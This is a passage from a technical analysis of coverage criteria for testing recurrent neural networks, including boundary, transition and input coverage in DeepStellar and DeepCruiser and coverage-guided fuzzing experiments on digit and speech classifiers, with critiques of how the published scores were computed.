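The n-step boundary coverage (n-SBCov) of a test set is the share it visits of all the unvisited cells at most n steps from the training region. If B_n is the set of these cells,

n-SBCov(T, M) = |Ŝ_T ∩ B_n| / |B_n|

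Five cells are at distance 1, four at distance 2 and one at distance 3. Of these ten cells, the test traces visit only cell 20, at distance 1, so their 1-, 2- and 3-step scores are 1/5, 1/9 and 1/10.

In DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues call the same criterion "k-step" boundary coverage, although they also use k for the number of principal components. The later change to n avoids the clash. Their short paper on the DeepStellar software omits boundary coverage and lists only the basic and weighted criteria.

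The example so far counts only cells inside the grid. But cells 00, 01 and 10 lie along its edge. If the grid continues outwards to hold values beyond the training bounds, four more cells are one step from the training region, so the 1-step denominator rises from 5 to 9. The effect increases with distance:

| Steps | Cells inside the grid | Score | Cells with the grid extended | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
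| 1 | 5 | 1/5 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 9 | 1/9 | 22 | 1/22 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/10 | 39 | 1/39 |

Du and colleagues do not say whether their scores include cells beyond the grid's edge, but judging by their figures, the scores appear to. Configuration (3, 5) has 125 cells, and the LSTM classifier's training region contains 109 abstract states. That leaves 16 unvisited cells inside the grid, or at most a few more if some of the 109 lie just past its edge. If the score counted only these cells, about 20 at most, visiting even one would give roughly 5%. The published 3-step score with adversarial images is 0.4%, which is possible only if the denominator includes hundreds of cells beyond the edge.

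The number of steps is also a poor measure of how unusual a hidden state is. Because interval widths differ between axes, one step on the first principal component is usually a larger change than one on the third. Three steps span 60% of the range seen in training on a grid with five intervals per axis, but only 30% on a grid with ten. A 3-step score from one grid is therefore not comparable with a 3-step score from another.

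### Why full boundary coverage is out of reach

Boundary scores in DeepStellar's experiments stayed at or below about 2%. The denominator is very large and probably contains many cells that no input can reach, so these scores do not mean that 98% of the testing was left undone.

The number of cells within n steps of a single cell, counting the cell itself, is

Σ 2^i · C(k, i) · C(n, i)

where i runs from 0 to k and C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k. Here i is the number of axes on which the other cell differs. There are C(k, i) ways to choose these axes, two directions on each, and C(n, i) ways to divide at most n steps among them with at least one step on each. This gives:

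| Steps | 2 axes | 3 axes | 6 axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 3 | 25 | 63 | 377 |
| 6 | 85 | 377 | 8,989 |

A real training region has fewer boundary cells than one might expect from these numbers, because neighbouring cells share most of their surroundings. But if the training data filled a block of ten by ten by ten cells, 2,168 cells outside the block would still lie within three steps of it, and 5,560 within six. A test set of 100 digit images has only 2,800 hidden states, so it could not cover all 5,560 cells even if each state landed in a different one.

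More test inputs would remove that limit, but not those that come from the network. For an LSTM, the vectors in the *tool demo* are outputs h = o ∗ tanh(c). Neither the gate o nor tanh can exceed 1 in absolute value, so every number in h lies between −1 and 1. A coordinate on a principal axis is a weighted sum of these numbers minus a constant, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. For 128 numbers, the coordinate must therefore lie in an interval of width 2√128, or about 22.6.

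In the earlier example, the axis runs from −4 to 6 in five intervals, each 2 wide. Values spanning a range of 22.6 can fall in at most 13 such intervals. Adding six intervals on each side of the original five makes 17, so at least four must stay empty for any input, even pure noise.

Most unreachable cells are probably much closer in. The same weights compute all 128 numbers from the same row of pixels and the same previous hidden state, so the coordinates can't vary independently. In the example, a high value on the first axis might always come with a low value on the second. Cell 33 would then be unreachable, even though its value on each axis is ordinary.

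A single input that reaches a cell proves the cell is reachable, but failing to find one does not prove the cell is unreachable. In ordinary software, a programmer can sometimes read the code, see that no input can run a particular branch, and exclude that branch from the coverage total. A grid cell has no such code to read. Guo and colleagues describe Input Distribution Coverage, which addresses a similar problem for inputs. It represents each input by a few learned features, filters out inputs unlike the training data, and concentrates on feasible combinations of those features. A boundary criterion for hidden states would need a comparable list of feasible cells, which DeepStellar does not provide.

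Kim and colleagues' requirement that a score have a known maximum applies to n-SBCov. Its formal maximum is 100%, but the highest score that any test set could achieve may be 50% or 3%. Testers cannot tell which, so the percentage does not help them decide when to stop. A plain count of the cells visited outside the training region would at least not imply a target of 100%. Guo and colleagues note that several other criteria for neural networks use absolute counts because they lack a clear upper limit, although this makes networks harder to compare.

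### Faults, rare inputs and unrealistic inputs

Suppose test E, which visits cell 20, is a spoken sentence. The cell number would be the same in three different cases. If the speaker has an accent that was rare in the training data and the network transcribes the sentence perfectly, the test shows that the network works a little beyond its profile. If the network gets that speaker's sentence wrong, the test has found a defect. If a mutation has made the recording unintelligible even to people, it doesn't matter whether the transcript is right.

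Ordinary inputs sometimes leave the training range. On LeNet-1, a small image classifier, Ma and colleagues found that the 10,000 standard MNIST test images took neuron outputs beyond 43.3% of the upper and lower limits recorded in training. For two larger networks the figures were 9.1% and 8.6%. Chance explains some of this. If 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from the same source, a neuron's highest output over all 70,000 has a one-in-seven chance of coming from a test image, so about 14% would be expected by chance. The 43.3% figure suggests some further difference between the two sets of images, or neurons that tend to reach their extremes together.

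Many of the LeNet-1 outputs that fell outside the training range were also only slightly outside it. When Ma and colleagues moved each limit outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's output, corner-case coverage fell from 43.3% to 8.7%. With the original limits, adding 10,000 adversarial images to the test set raised coverage to between 44.2% and 49.0%, depending on the attack, so ordinary images already covered most of the corner cases that the larger sets did. Adversarial images made a clearer difference on ResNet-50, a much larger network, where one attack raised coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%.

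The same reasoning suggests a baseline for hidden states. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of observations so far whose kind has occurred exactly once. In the example, two of the 12 training visits are to cells with a single visit, which gives 2/12, or 17%. One of the eight hidden states in the test traces, or 12.5%, fell outside the training region. These samples are far too small for the comparison to mean much, and successive hidden states are not independent. But with millions of training states, a tester could use such an estimate to judge whether a test set leaves the training region more often than fresh ordinary data would.

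A network can also fail without leaving the training region. The 10,000 adversarial images that added nothing to the LSTM digit classifier's BSCov with configuration (2, 5) also left both boundary scores at 0.0%, although the network misclassified all of them. Only about 70 cells lie within three steps of a five-by-five grid, so a single visit to any of them would have produced a score above 1%. All of these errors therefore happened either inside the training region or, much less likely, beyond the cells the criterion counts. Ma and colleagues likewise expect defects both inside and outside the training region.

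Unrealistic inputs are a serious problem for boundary coverage because they can easily raise the score. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) examined tests from three generators for image networks. They trained a model to estimate how likely an image is, given the training data, and called an image invalid if its estimate fell below a threshold. For MNIST, they set the threshold where it best separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid.

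They then measured neuron boundary coverage, the share of the neurons' training limits that the tests exceed, separately for valid and invalid tests. DeepXplore, one of the generators, was run on four MNIST networks. Its invalid tests covered between 1.8% and 3.4% of the limits, while its valid tests covered none on three of the networks and 0.2% on the fourth. A tester choosing between these test sets by coverage would have picked the less realistic images.

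The pattern did not always hold. On photographs of house numbers, DeepXplore's valid tests covered more of the boundary than its invalid ones on two of four networks. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) offers a general reason for such differences, which is that the validity of generated inputs depends heavily on how a generator represents and perturbs them. All the networks Dola and colleagues tested were feed-forward, so their results apply to hidden states only by analogy, though the analogy is close because both kinds of boundary coverage reward a test for producing internal values that the training data did not.

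Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, tried to separate test images inside the training distribution from those outside it by scoring how far each generated image lay from that distribution. The cut-off was the 99th percentile of the training images' scores. When neuron coverage guided testing on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, applying the cut-off reduced the number of error cases from 24,646 to 10,983. On MNIST, error cases fell only from 12,332 to 10,757. Correctly classified MNIST tests fell much more sharply, from 999 to 208, so an image can evidently be far from the training data by this measure and still get the right label.

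Berend also retrained the networks on the errors. On a separate set of 2,000 error cases, networks retrained on errors close to the training distribution were 10.05% more accurate than those retrained on errors chosen at random. Retraining only on errors far from that distribution lowered accuracy by 54.62% on average. A developer who tries to repair a network by adding every failed test to the training set could therefore do more harm than good.

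For state coverage, a tester could apply the same kind of filter before counting boundary cells, and then check the output of each remaining test. The filter has to work on the input. The hidden state already placed the test outside the training region, so filtering on it would remove rare valid inputs along with unrealistic ones. Even an input filter with a cut-off at the 99th percentile rejects 1% of the training images, which are likely to include some of the unusual but valid cases that boundary coverage is meant to find.

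## Coverage of transitions

State coverage ignores the order in which a trace visits its cells. On the four-by-four grid, the traces 00-10-11-21 and 00-11-10-21 visit the same four cells and so have the same basic state coverage, but they share no moves. DeepCruiser notes that two inputs can cover identical abstract states and still differ in their transitions. In speech, the order of sounds affects meaning. For example, "top" and "pot" contain much the same sounds in opposite orders.

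### Basic transition coverage

Let δ̂_M be the set of abstract transitions seen in profiling and δ̂_T the set that the test inputs take. Basic transition coverage (BTCov) is the share of the first set that also belongs to the second:

BTCov(T, M) = |δ̂_T ∩ δ̂_M| / |δ̂_M|

In the running example, profiling recorded six transitions. Test D (00-10-11-12) covers three of them: 00 → 10, 10 → 11 and 11 → 12. Test E (00-10-20-21) repeats 00 → 10 and makes two transitions that appear in no training trace. BTCov is therefore 3/6, or 50%, although the two tests visit five of the six states. Test E's visit to cell 21 counts toward state coverage but not transition coverage, because the test reaches it from cell 20, not cell 11.

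A transition that was not recorded during profiling adds nothing to coverage, even when both of its cells lie inside the training region. DeepStellar has a boundary criterion for unvisited states but no counterpart for transitions. With configuration (3, 10), the abstract model of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 has 595 states, which form 354,025 ordered pairs, and profiling recorded transitions for only 13,643 of them. Some of the other transitions are surely impossible for the network, but others may be unusual ones that a tester would want to see.

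Transition coverage can still rise after state coverage has stopped rising. Du and colleagues found that the 10,000 adversarial images that added no states on the LSTM digit classifier's (2, 5) grid raised BTCov from 57.1%, the score of the 100 ordinary images, to 85.3%. The adversarial images covered about 46 recorded transitions that the ordinary images had missed, all between cells already covered. Part of the increase may be due to the adversarial set being a hundred times as large, since Du and colleagues did not test 10,000 additional ordinary images for comparison.

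### Full and partial coverage

Du and colleagues state that basic transition coverage subsumes basic state coverage. In software testing, one criterion subsumes another if every test set that fully satisfies the first also fully satisfies the second. This holds here because every state in the training region is at one end of some recorded transition, so a test set that covers all the recorded transitions also visits all those states.

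A test set can cover every state without covering every transition. Suppose it repeats training traces A and B and adds a one-element input that moves from 00 to 01 and stops. The test set visits all six states but never takes the transition 01 → 11, so BSCov is 100% and BTCov is 5/6.

Subsumption does not determine which partial score is higher. BTCov is often lower than state coverage, as in the example, but it can be higher. A model could have four central states with all 16 possible transitions among them, including self-transitions, and four outlying states that each have one incoming transition and no outgoing ones. A test set that fully covers only the centre would cover 16 of the 20 transitions (80%) but only half the states.

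Nor do the two criteria have to agree about which of two test sets is better. Du and colleagues added 1,100 slightly perturbed recordings to 100 ordinary ones, and separately added 1,100 adversarial recordings to the same 100. On DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with configuration (3, 10), the scores were:

| Test set | BSCov | BTCov |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 23.5% |
| Ordinary and perturbed | 74.5% | 37.9% |
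| Ordinary and adversarial | 74.1% | 44.0% |

The adversarial recordings cover clearly more transitions than the perturbed ones, but slightly fewer states. A tester who measured only state coverage would see almost no difference between the two larger sets.

A test set that misses a state also misses every transition into it. Every state except the starting one has at least one recorded transition into it from another state, so the number of missed states can't exceed the number of missed transitions. This limit is of little use with 13,643 transitions and 595 states, because missing 5% of the transitions means missing 682, which is more than the total number of states.

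### Whether transitions reveal more about errors

Golshanrad and Faghih tested whether each criterion picks out inputs on which a network's accuracy differs from normal. They made 1,000 test suites of 1,000 inputs each by rotating and zooming digit images or changing the speed and pitch of spoken commands and adding noise. For each criterion, they compared accuracy on whole suites with accuracy on the parts of the suites that reached the areas the criterion counts. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and considered a gap significant if the probability of one that large arising by chance was below 5%.

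The comparison covered ten settings, combining five networks with two ways of building the abstract states. Both transition criteria gave a significant difference in all ten settings, while basic state coverage gave one in only five. This suggests that transition coverage is more consistently related to accuracy.

This result doesn't establish that a test set with higher BTCov will expose more errors. With 1,000 suites, even a small difference can be significant, and a significant difference could mean that accuracy was either higher or lower in the covered areas. Inputs that follow recorded transitions might well be the easier ones.

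### Weighted transition coverage

Weighted transition coverage (WTCov) gives each transition a weight w(ŝ, ŝ′):

WTCov(T, M) = Σ w(ŝ, ŝ′) over covered transitions / Σ w(ŝ, ŝ′) over recorded transitions

A covered transition is one in both δ̂_T and δ̂_M. There are two natural ways to base the weights on the training data. One is the transition probability from the Markov chain, which is the share of moves out of a particular state. The other is the overall frequency, which is the share of all moves in the training data. For the example, they are:

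| Transition | Taken by the tests | Transition probability | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 → 10 | yes | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 00 → 01 | no | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 10 → 11 | yes | 1 | 2/9 |
| 01 → 11 | no | 1 | 1/9 |
| 11 → 21 | no | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 11 → 12 | yes | 1/3 | 1/9 |

If the weights are transition probabilities, the covered transitions have a total weight of 2 out of 4, so WTCov is 50%. If the weights are overall frequencies, WTCov is 5/9, or about 56%.

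The difference can be much larger in a real model. If training enters a cell once and leaves it once, that exit has a transition probability of 1, the highest possible weight, even though it makes up almost none of the millions of moves in the data. An exit from a very common state can be one of the most frequent moves and still have a low transition probability, because the state has many exits.

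In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues define the default weight as the transition probability. But they introduce WTCov as accounting for each transition's relative frequency, and they say in describing their experiments that the default favours transitions visited often in profiling. Both descriptions fit overall frequency better than transition probability.

### Which weights the experiments used

The published scores make it possible to check. Call a state a source if profiling recorded at least one transition out of it. The transition probabilities out of each source add up to 1, so the total weight of all transitions equals the number of sources. The most that a test set can earn from any source is 1, and it earns nothing from a source it doesn't visit. With the default weights, therefore,

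WTCov(T, M) ≤ number of sources the tests visit / number of sources

The example has four sources, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the tests visit three of them. WTCov could therefore be at most 75%, but it is 50%.

For the 100 ordinary recordings on DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with configuration (3, 10), BSCov is 67.9%, and Du and colleagues report a WTCov of 95.5%. WTCov could be no higher than 67.9% if every state were a source, so the reported value is inconsistent with counting every state as one.

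The default weights could produce this score only if many states had no outgoing transitions. The recordings visit about 404 of the 595 states, so at most 404/0.955, or 423, states could have outgoing transitions. The other 172 would have to occur only at the last step of training recordings. The LSTM digit classifier with the same configuration has a BSCov of 54.6% and a WTCov of 77.8%, which would require at least 189 such states out of 632. It seems unlikely that so many states would occur only at the last step.

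The scores with inverted weights, which Du and colleagues call WTCov′, provide a second check. As with states, the inverted weight appears to be 1 − w. The inverted weights then sum to the number of transitions minus the sum of the original weights. The original weights sum to 1 if they are overall frequencies, but to the number of source states if they are transition probabilities.

On a coarse grid this makes a visible difference. The LSTM classifier has 162 recorded transitions with configuration (2, 5), and the 100 ordinary images have a BTCov of 57.1% and a WTCov of 99.0%. By the bound above, there can be at most 24 sources. The two kinds of weight predict:

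| Original weight w | Calculation of WTCov′ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequency | (0.571 × 162 − 0.99 × 1)/(162 − 1) | 56.8% |
| Transition probability, 24 sources | (0.571 × 162 − 0.99 × 24)/(162 − 24) | 49.8% |

The published score is 56.8%. Overall frequencies also reproduce 13 of the 15 rows in the main table of coverage results, and miss the other two by less than one percentage point. The experiments therefore almost certainly used overall frequencies instead of the default in the definition, although Du and colleagues do not mention a change of weights.

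An implementation of WTCov that follows the written definition should therefore give lower scores than the published ones. A published WTCov of 95.5% means that 95.5% of the transitions in the training data, counting repeats, were ones that the 100 recordings also made, even though these recordings covered only 23.5% of the distinct transitions. On average, a covered transition was about 69 times as frequent as a missed one. Like weighted state coverage, this version of WTCov can do little to distinguish one reasonable test set from another.

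The default weights would avoid that problem by giving every source the same total weight, however rarely it occurs in training. But they can give a lot of influence to probabilities estimated from one or two moves.

WTCov′ adds little to BTCov because, with thousands of transitions, each overall frequency w is so small that 1 − w is almost exactly 1. The two scores agree to the first decimal place in most of the published rows. Inverting transition probabilities instead would give a weight of 1 − 1 = 0 to the exit from any state that has only one, as cells 10 and 01 do in the example. Covering that exit would then not raise a test set's score, even if training had visited the state only once.

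Golshanrad and Faghih describe weighted transition coverage as favouring infrequent transitions. This is true of WTCov′, but the default version favours frequent ones. If they also implemented the criterion as they describe it, their significant results for it apply to something closer to WTCov′.

### Coverage of inputs

Different inputs can cause the same transition. A speech recogniser might move from one cell to another on either a vowel or a cough, and BTCov counts the transition as covered once either has been tested. DeepCruiser's two input-dependent criteria, which DeepStellar lacks, distinguish these cases.

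Input space coverage (ISCov) compares the kinds of input that the network received in each abstract state. Let X̂_M(ŝ) be the set of abstract inputs that occurred in state ŝ during profiling, and X̂_T(ŝ) the set that occurred there during testing. Then

ISCov(T, M) = Σ |X̂_T(ŝ)| / Σ |X̂_M(ŝ)|

The numerator sums over the training-region states that the tests visit, and the denominator sums over all states in the training region.

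In the example, suppose there are two abstract inputs, a and b. The training inputs are aaa for trace A, aab for trace B and baa for trace C. The network therefore received both a and b in cells 00 and 11, but only a in cells 10 and 01, for a total of six combinations of state and input. Test D is aab and test E is aba. Inside the training region, the tests produce four combinations: a in 00, a and b in 10, and b in 11. ISCov is 4/6, or 67%.

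One of those four, b in cell 10, never occurred in training, but it counts because the formula does not restrict test inputs to those seen in profiling. A test set that presented both inputs in all six cells would score 12/6, or 200%. The missing restriction is probably a mistake, since a share should not exceed 100%. Counting only combinations that also occurred in profiling gives 3/6, or 50%.

Weighted input coverage (WICov) includes that restriction and also considers where each input leads:

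WICov(T, M) = Σ Σ Σ Pr_x̂(ŝ, ŝ′) / Σ |X̂_M(ŝ)|

The three sums in the numerator run over the states ŝ that both training and tests visit, the abstract inputs x̂ that occur in ŝ during both, and the next states ŝ′ that the tests reach from ŝ. The probability Pr_x̂(ŝ, ŝ′) is the share of training transitions from ŝ on input x̂ that led to ŝ′. In the example, each pair of state and input leads to a single next state, so WICov is 3/6.

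The weighting matters when an input has several possible outcomes. In DeepCruiser's example, one abstract input leads from a state to either of two others, with probability 1/2 each. A test that presents this input and reaches only one of those two states gets full credit under ISCov but half credit under WICov.

Du and colleagues call ISCov and BTCov incomparable, meaning that full coverage on one does not guarantee full coverage on the other. In the case just described, a test set can include the input and still miss one of the two transitions. If a vowel and a cough both cause the same transition, a test set can cover that transition without including a cough. Full WICov guarantees full coverage on both, because it requires every recorded input in every state and every next state those inputs led to.

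If all inputs belonged to a single abstract input, WICov would reduce to WTCov with transition probabilities as weights. Du and colleagues may have kept this weighting from DeepCruiser when they dropped the inputs, which would explain why DeepStellar's experiments seem to have used different weights from the default in its definition.

### Longer paths

A test set can cover every recorded transition and still miss some sequences of transitions. Suppose it contains only training traces B (00-10-11-12) and C (00-01-11-21). Together they cover all six transitions, so BTCov is 100%. However, neither contains the two-step path 10-11-21 from trace A, so the test set covers four of the five two-step paths in the training traces.

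A tester could count two-step paths the same way as transitions, but the number of possible paths grows quickly with path length. In the model of DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with configuration (3, 10), a state has about 23 outgoing transitions on average. If the transitions were spread evenly across states, there would be about 313,000 two-step paths and 7.2 million three-step paths. Counting only the paths seen in profiling would shorten the list, but most of those paths would be rare, and a small test set would cover very few of them. Guo and colleagues list path-wise criteria for feed-forward and convolutional networks, where the number of layers limits the length of a path.

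Huang and colleagues instead reduce the LSTM's output vector h at each step to a single number, such as the absolute value of the sum of its entries, and follow that number over a chosen range of steps. They divide the resulting curve into w segments of equal length, average each segment, and replace each average with a letter for the band of values it falls in, so a long sequence becomes a short word such as "acbab". Temporal coverage is based on how many of the possible words the tests produce.

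Step-wise coverage checks whether the hidden state h changes by more than a threshold from one step to the next. In a film-review classifier, words such as "horrible" and "fun" cause larger changes than "movie" or "had". The metric detects large changes but, unlike BTCov, does not record where in the hidden-state space they begin or end.

The number of possible words also grows exponentially with the number of segments. Three letters and five segments give 3⁵ = 243 words, and ten segments give 59,049. The tool described in *testRNN* (2019) lets the user choose the number of letters, which helps keep the total manageable. Reducing each vector to one number also loses a lot of information, since very different vectors can have the same sum. An abstract state on a grid retains more about each step, while temporal coverage retains more about how the steps follow one another. Because Huang and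 colleagues tie their conditions to particular steps, a pause at the start of a recording can change which conditions the recording satisfies.

Huang and colleagues criticise DeepStellar's criteria for ignoring temporal relations. This criticism is too strong for BTCov, which depends on the order of each pair of successive states, but it is fair for relations that span more than two states. In their comparison, testRNN could achieve good coverage on DeepStellar's criteria, but DeepStellar did not achieve good coverage on testRNN's.

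BTCov also doesn't measure how many times a transition repeats. If a hidden state stays in one cell during a silence, the first step covers the transition from that cell to itself, and the next 300 steps add nothing. A fault that appears only after a long silence would not change BTCov until the hidden state made a new transition.

Dependencies across many steps are harder still. In "the keys that I left beside the old wooden cabinet are missing", a language model has to retain the information that "keys" is plural until it reaches "are". If the hidden state carries this information along a direction that PCA has dropped, the singular and plural versions of the sentence can pass through exactly the same cells. In that case, counting longer paths would not distinguish the two versions, because their paths would also be the same.

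Golshanrad and Faghih measured the whole trace by multiplying the probabilities of all its transitions. They used this product as one of six features in a decision tree that predicts whether the network will make an error. It had the lowest importance, 0.006 out of a total of 1, compared with 0.050 for the number of previously unseen transitions. The most important feature, at 0.777, was how often training inputs that ended in the same abstract state had received the same label. The product's low importance does not show that long paths are irrelevant to errors, because a product of single-step probabilities contains no information about which transitions tend to occur together, and it falls to zero if the trace includes even one transition that never occurred in training.

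## Generating tests to raise coverage

Coverage-guided fuzzing is the usual way to build a test set from a coverage score. It mutates existing inputs and keeps the mutants that increase coverage. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) credits one such tool, AFL, with finding hundreds of bugs in popular programs. In DeepStellar, Du and colleagues apply the method to recurrent networks, measuring coverage of abstract states and transitions instead of lines of code.

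### The loop

The program starts with a queue of seeds that the network handles correctly, then repeats these steps until time runs out:

1. Pick an input from the queue.
2. Choose a transformation and its strength at random, and use it to make a set of mutants.
3. Run each mutant through the network and map its trace onto the grid.
4. If the network's answer is wrong, store the mutant as a failure.
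5. If the answer is right and the mutant adds coverage, put it in the queue. Otherwise discard it.

Du and colleagues tried two versions of the last step. State guidance keeps a correct mutant if it visits a state in the training region that no input in the queue has visited. Transition guidance keeps a correct mutant if it takes a recorded transition that no input in the queue has taken.

The two can disagree about the same mutant. On the four-by-four grid from the earlier example, suppose the queue contains one seed with the trace 00-10-11-12, and the loop produces three mutants in this order:

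| Trace of the mutant | Answer | State guidance | Transition guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00-10-20-21 | right | keeps it for state 21 | discards it |
| 00-10-11-21 | right | discards it | keeps it for 11 → 21 |
| 00-01-11-12 | wrong | stores a failure | stores a failure |

The first mutant has the same trace as test E, whose moves into and out of cell 20 don't count. Only the third mutant visits cell 01, but the algorithm updates coverage only from the queue, so cell 01 stays uncovered until a mutant reaches it and the network gives the right answer.

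Coverage affects only which mutants the loop keeps. The transformations are random and do not steer an input towards a particular uncovered state. Huang and colleagues' tool, testRNN, does steer inputs once random changes stop raising coverage. It takes the test closest to meeting an unmet condition, mutates it, keeps the mutants that come closer still, and repeats.

### Transformations in place of a known answer

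Step 4 uses metamorphic transformations, so each mutant keeps the label of its seed. Du and colleagues transform images by changing contrast or brightness, translating, scaling, shearing, rotating, or adding white noise. Speech requires different transformations, such as changing speed or volume.

Because the loop mutates earlier mutants, small changes can add up. For example, if each mutation can rotate an image by up to 15 degrees, twelve full rotations in the same direction turn a 6 into a 9. The loop can keep the image as long as the network classifies it as a 6, then record a failure when the network correctly classifies it as a 9.

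A limit on the total change from the original seed would prevent this. Guo and colleagues' survey of coverage-guided testing lists such a limit for *DeepHunter* (2018), a fuzzer for feed-forward networks, but not for DeepStellar. Du and colleagues say they chose conservative settings for their image transformations, and they may have limited the total change without reporting it.

Huang and colleagues record which seed each mutant came from, and count a failure only if the mutant lies within a fixed distance of that seed. This stops the drift, but pixel distance is a crude measure of change in meaning. Moving a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixels but leaves it readable.

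Wrong labels are a practical problem with generated tests. According to Guo and colleagues, Riccio and colleagues (2023) compared test generators and found that they often failed to preserve the correct label. Du and colleagues do not report checking a sample of their failures by eye.

### The MNIST experiment

Du and colleagues tested the loop on their LSTM and GRU digit classifiers, starting from 100 test images that both networks classify correctly. They used configuration (3, 10), which gives 632 states and 6,186 transitions for the LSTM, and 606 states and 9,973 transitions for the GRU. They ran each strategy for six hours on each network, by which time coverage had mostly stopped rising. They repeated every run five times and report averages.

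They compared the two kinds of guidance with random testing, which ignores coverage, and with DeepTest, which tries to raise neuron coverage on the unrolled network. The results were:

| Network | Strategy | BSCov | BTCov | 3-SBCov | Unique failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Seeds only | 54.59% | 15.13% | 0.00% | – |
| LSTM | State guidance | 97.78% | 53.43% | 1.50% | 87,596 |
| LSTM | Transition guidance | 97.78% | 96.43% | 2.00% | 41,614 |
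| LSTM | Random testing | 86.23% | 73.88% | 1.86% | 2,219 |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.35% | 26.23% | 0.07% | 300 |
| GRU | Seeds only | 63.20% | 14.42% | 0.00% | – |
| GRU | State guidance | 95.87% | 42.80% | 0.78% | 69,777 |
| GRU | Transition guidance | 96.04% | 93.89% | 1.24% | 35,228 |
| GRU | Random testing | 88.78% | 71.82% | 0.85% | 19,738 |
| GRU | DeepTest | 68.98% | 21.32% | 0.00% | 244 |

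Guidance clearly raises the coverage score it targets. But transition guidance, which had the highest coverage, found only about half as many failures as state guidance on both networks. Random testing also found far fewer failures than state guidance, even though it covered more transitions. Ranking the four generated test sets by BTCov would put the one with the most failures third.

The coverage scores probably leave out the failed mutants. On the same LSTM and grid, 100 ordinary images and 10,000 adversarial ones together covered 60.3% of the transitions, so the 87,596 failed mutants and the queue would probably have covered more than 53.43%.

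If the scores were measured on the queues alone, the test sets could differ more than tenfold in size. On the LSTM, state guidance raised the number of covered states from 345 to 618. Every mutant it kept had to add at least one state, so it kept at most 273. Transition guidance raised the number of covered transitions from 936 to about 5,965, so it could have kept about 5,000 mutants. In RNN-Test, Guo and colleagues warn that coverage values depend strongly on the number of test inputs.

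The size of the queue might also explain why state guidance found more failures. With a short queue, the loop often returns to the few mutants that reached rare states, and these mutants may already be close to an error. A long queue probably contains more ordinary images. It could also leave less of the six hours for running tests, because the algorithm updates coverage for the whole queue whenever it adds a mutant. Du and colleagues do not report the queue sizes or the number of mutants each strategy tried, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

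### The advantage over random testing

Tests guided by state coverage found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM and 3.5 times as many on the GRU. Tests guided by transition coverage found 19 and 1.8 times as many, respectively. The abstract of the DeepStellar paper gives the advantage as "three times", while Du and colleagues' short paper on the software gives it as 3 to 40 times.

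Most of the difference between the networks comes from random testing. The other three strategies each found between 18% and 26% more failures on the LSTM than on the GRU. Random testing found about nine times as many on the GRU as on the LSTM, although the two networks are almost equally accurate and the seeds were the same. At the other strategies' ratios, it would have found roughly 24,000 failures on the LSTM, not 2,219. The printed figure may have lost a digit, but this is a guess, and 2,219 appears in both papers. If the count were around 22,000, state guidance would have found about four times as many failures as random testing, close to the "three times" in the abstract.

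Even a three- or fourfold advantage does not show that abstract states caused it. Du and colleagues do not specify whether random testing could build on its own mutants. If it altered only the original 100 seeds, its images were one transformation away from a seed, while the guided strategies could apply several in a row. Heavier distortion alone would then produce more failures. A fairer baseline would keep correct mutants at random, at the same rate as the guided strategy.

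The comparison with DeepTest is weaker still. State guidance found nearly 300 times as many failures as DeepTest on both networks, but random testing also beat DeepTest, by a factor of 7 on the LSTM and 81 on the GRU, so something other than the lack of abstract states must have limited DeepTest. In their survey, Guo and colleagues classify it as a greedy search that does not keep mutants as new seeds, so it differs from DeepStellar in both how it searches and what it measures.

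### Variation between runs

Du and colleagues give no standard deviation, range or significance test for the five runs, which matters because fuzzing results can vary a great deal from run to run. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with a newer fuzzer, AFLFast, on the program nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. Over 30 runs, however, AFLFast had the higher median, about 1,250 compared with 400 for AFL.

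Chance is unlikely to explain a nearly 300-fold gap, and state guidance beat transition guidance by about two to one on both networks. Smaller differences are harder to judge. All eight BSCov scores for generated tests correspond to whole numbers of states, such as 545 out of 632 for random testing on the LSTM, which is a little odd because an average over five runs would usually include a fraction. Either the runs agreed almost exactly or the published scores are not simple averages.

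According to *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), the recommended practice for evaluating ordinary fuzzers is 30 runs of 24 hours each, with a significance test and a measure of effect size. None of the studies it reviews used 30 runs, so DeepStellar's five runs are not unusual.

Run length and the choice of seeds can matter as much as the number of repeats. With one set of seeds for nm, Klees and colleagues found AFL significantly ahead of AFLFast after six hours but behind it after 24 hours. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in nm starting from an empty file, but 24 crashes starting from a small non-empty one. Du and colleagues used the same 100 images in every run, so repeated runs could not show how much the results depend on those images.

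### Failures and faults

A failure is an input that the network gets wrong, and a fault is the defect behind it. One fault can cause thousands of failures. Klees and colleagues measured this for the program cxxfilt by applying all its later patches and checking which crashes each one fixed. AFL had classified 57,142 crashing inputs as distinct based on their coverage, but nine patches fixed them all.

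The same doubt applies to the DeepStellar results, although a neural network has no patches to count in this way. The 87,596 failures on the LSTM came from 100 seeds, an average of 876 per seed. Du and colleagues call the failures unique but don't define the word. It presumably means that no two images are identical, in which case the same digit at two slightly different brightness levels counts twice. If the loop used the seven image transformations listed above, there are 700 combinations of a seed and a final transformation, with an average of 125 failures each.

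Huang and colleagues use "unique" to mean the number of different seeds that led to a failure. In one of their experiments, 10,000 random mutants of MNIST images produced 226 failures from 18 seeds, and 10,000 targeted mutants produced 244 failures from 32 seeds. Targeting raised the number of failures by 8% and the number of seeds that led to them by 78%. Counting seeds has limits, since two seeds can fail for the same reason and one seed can fail for several.

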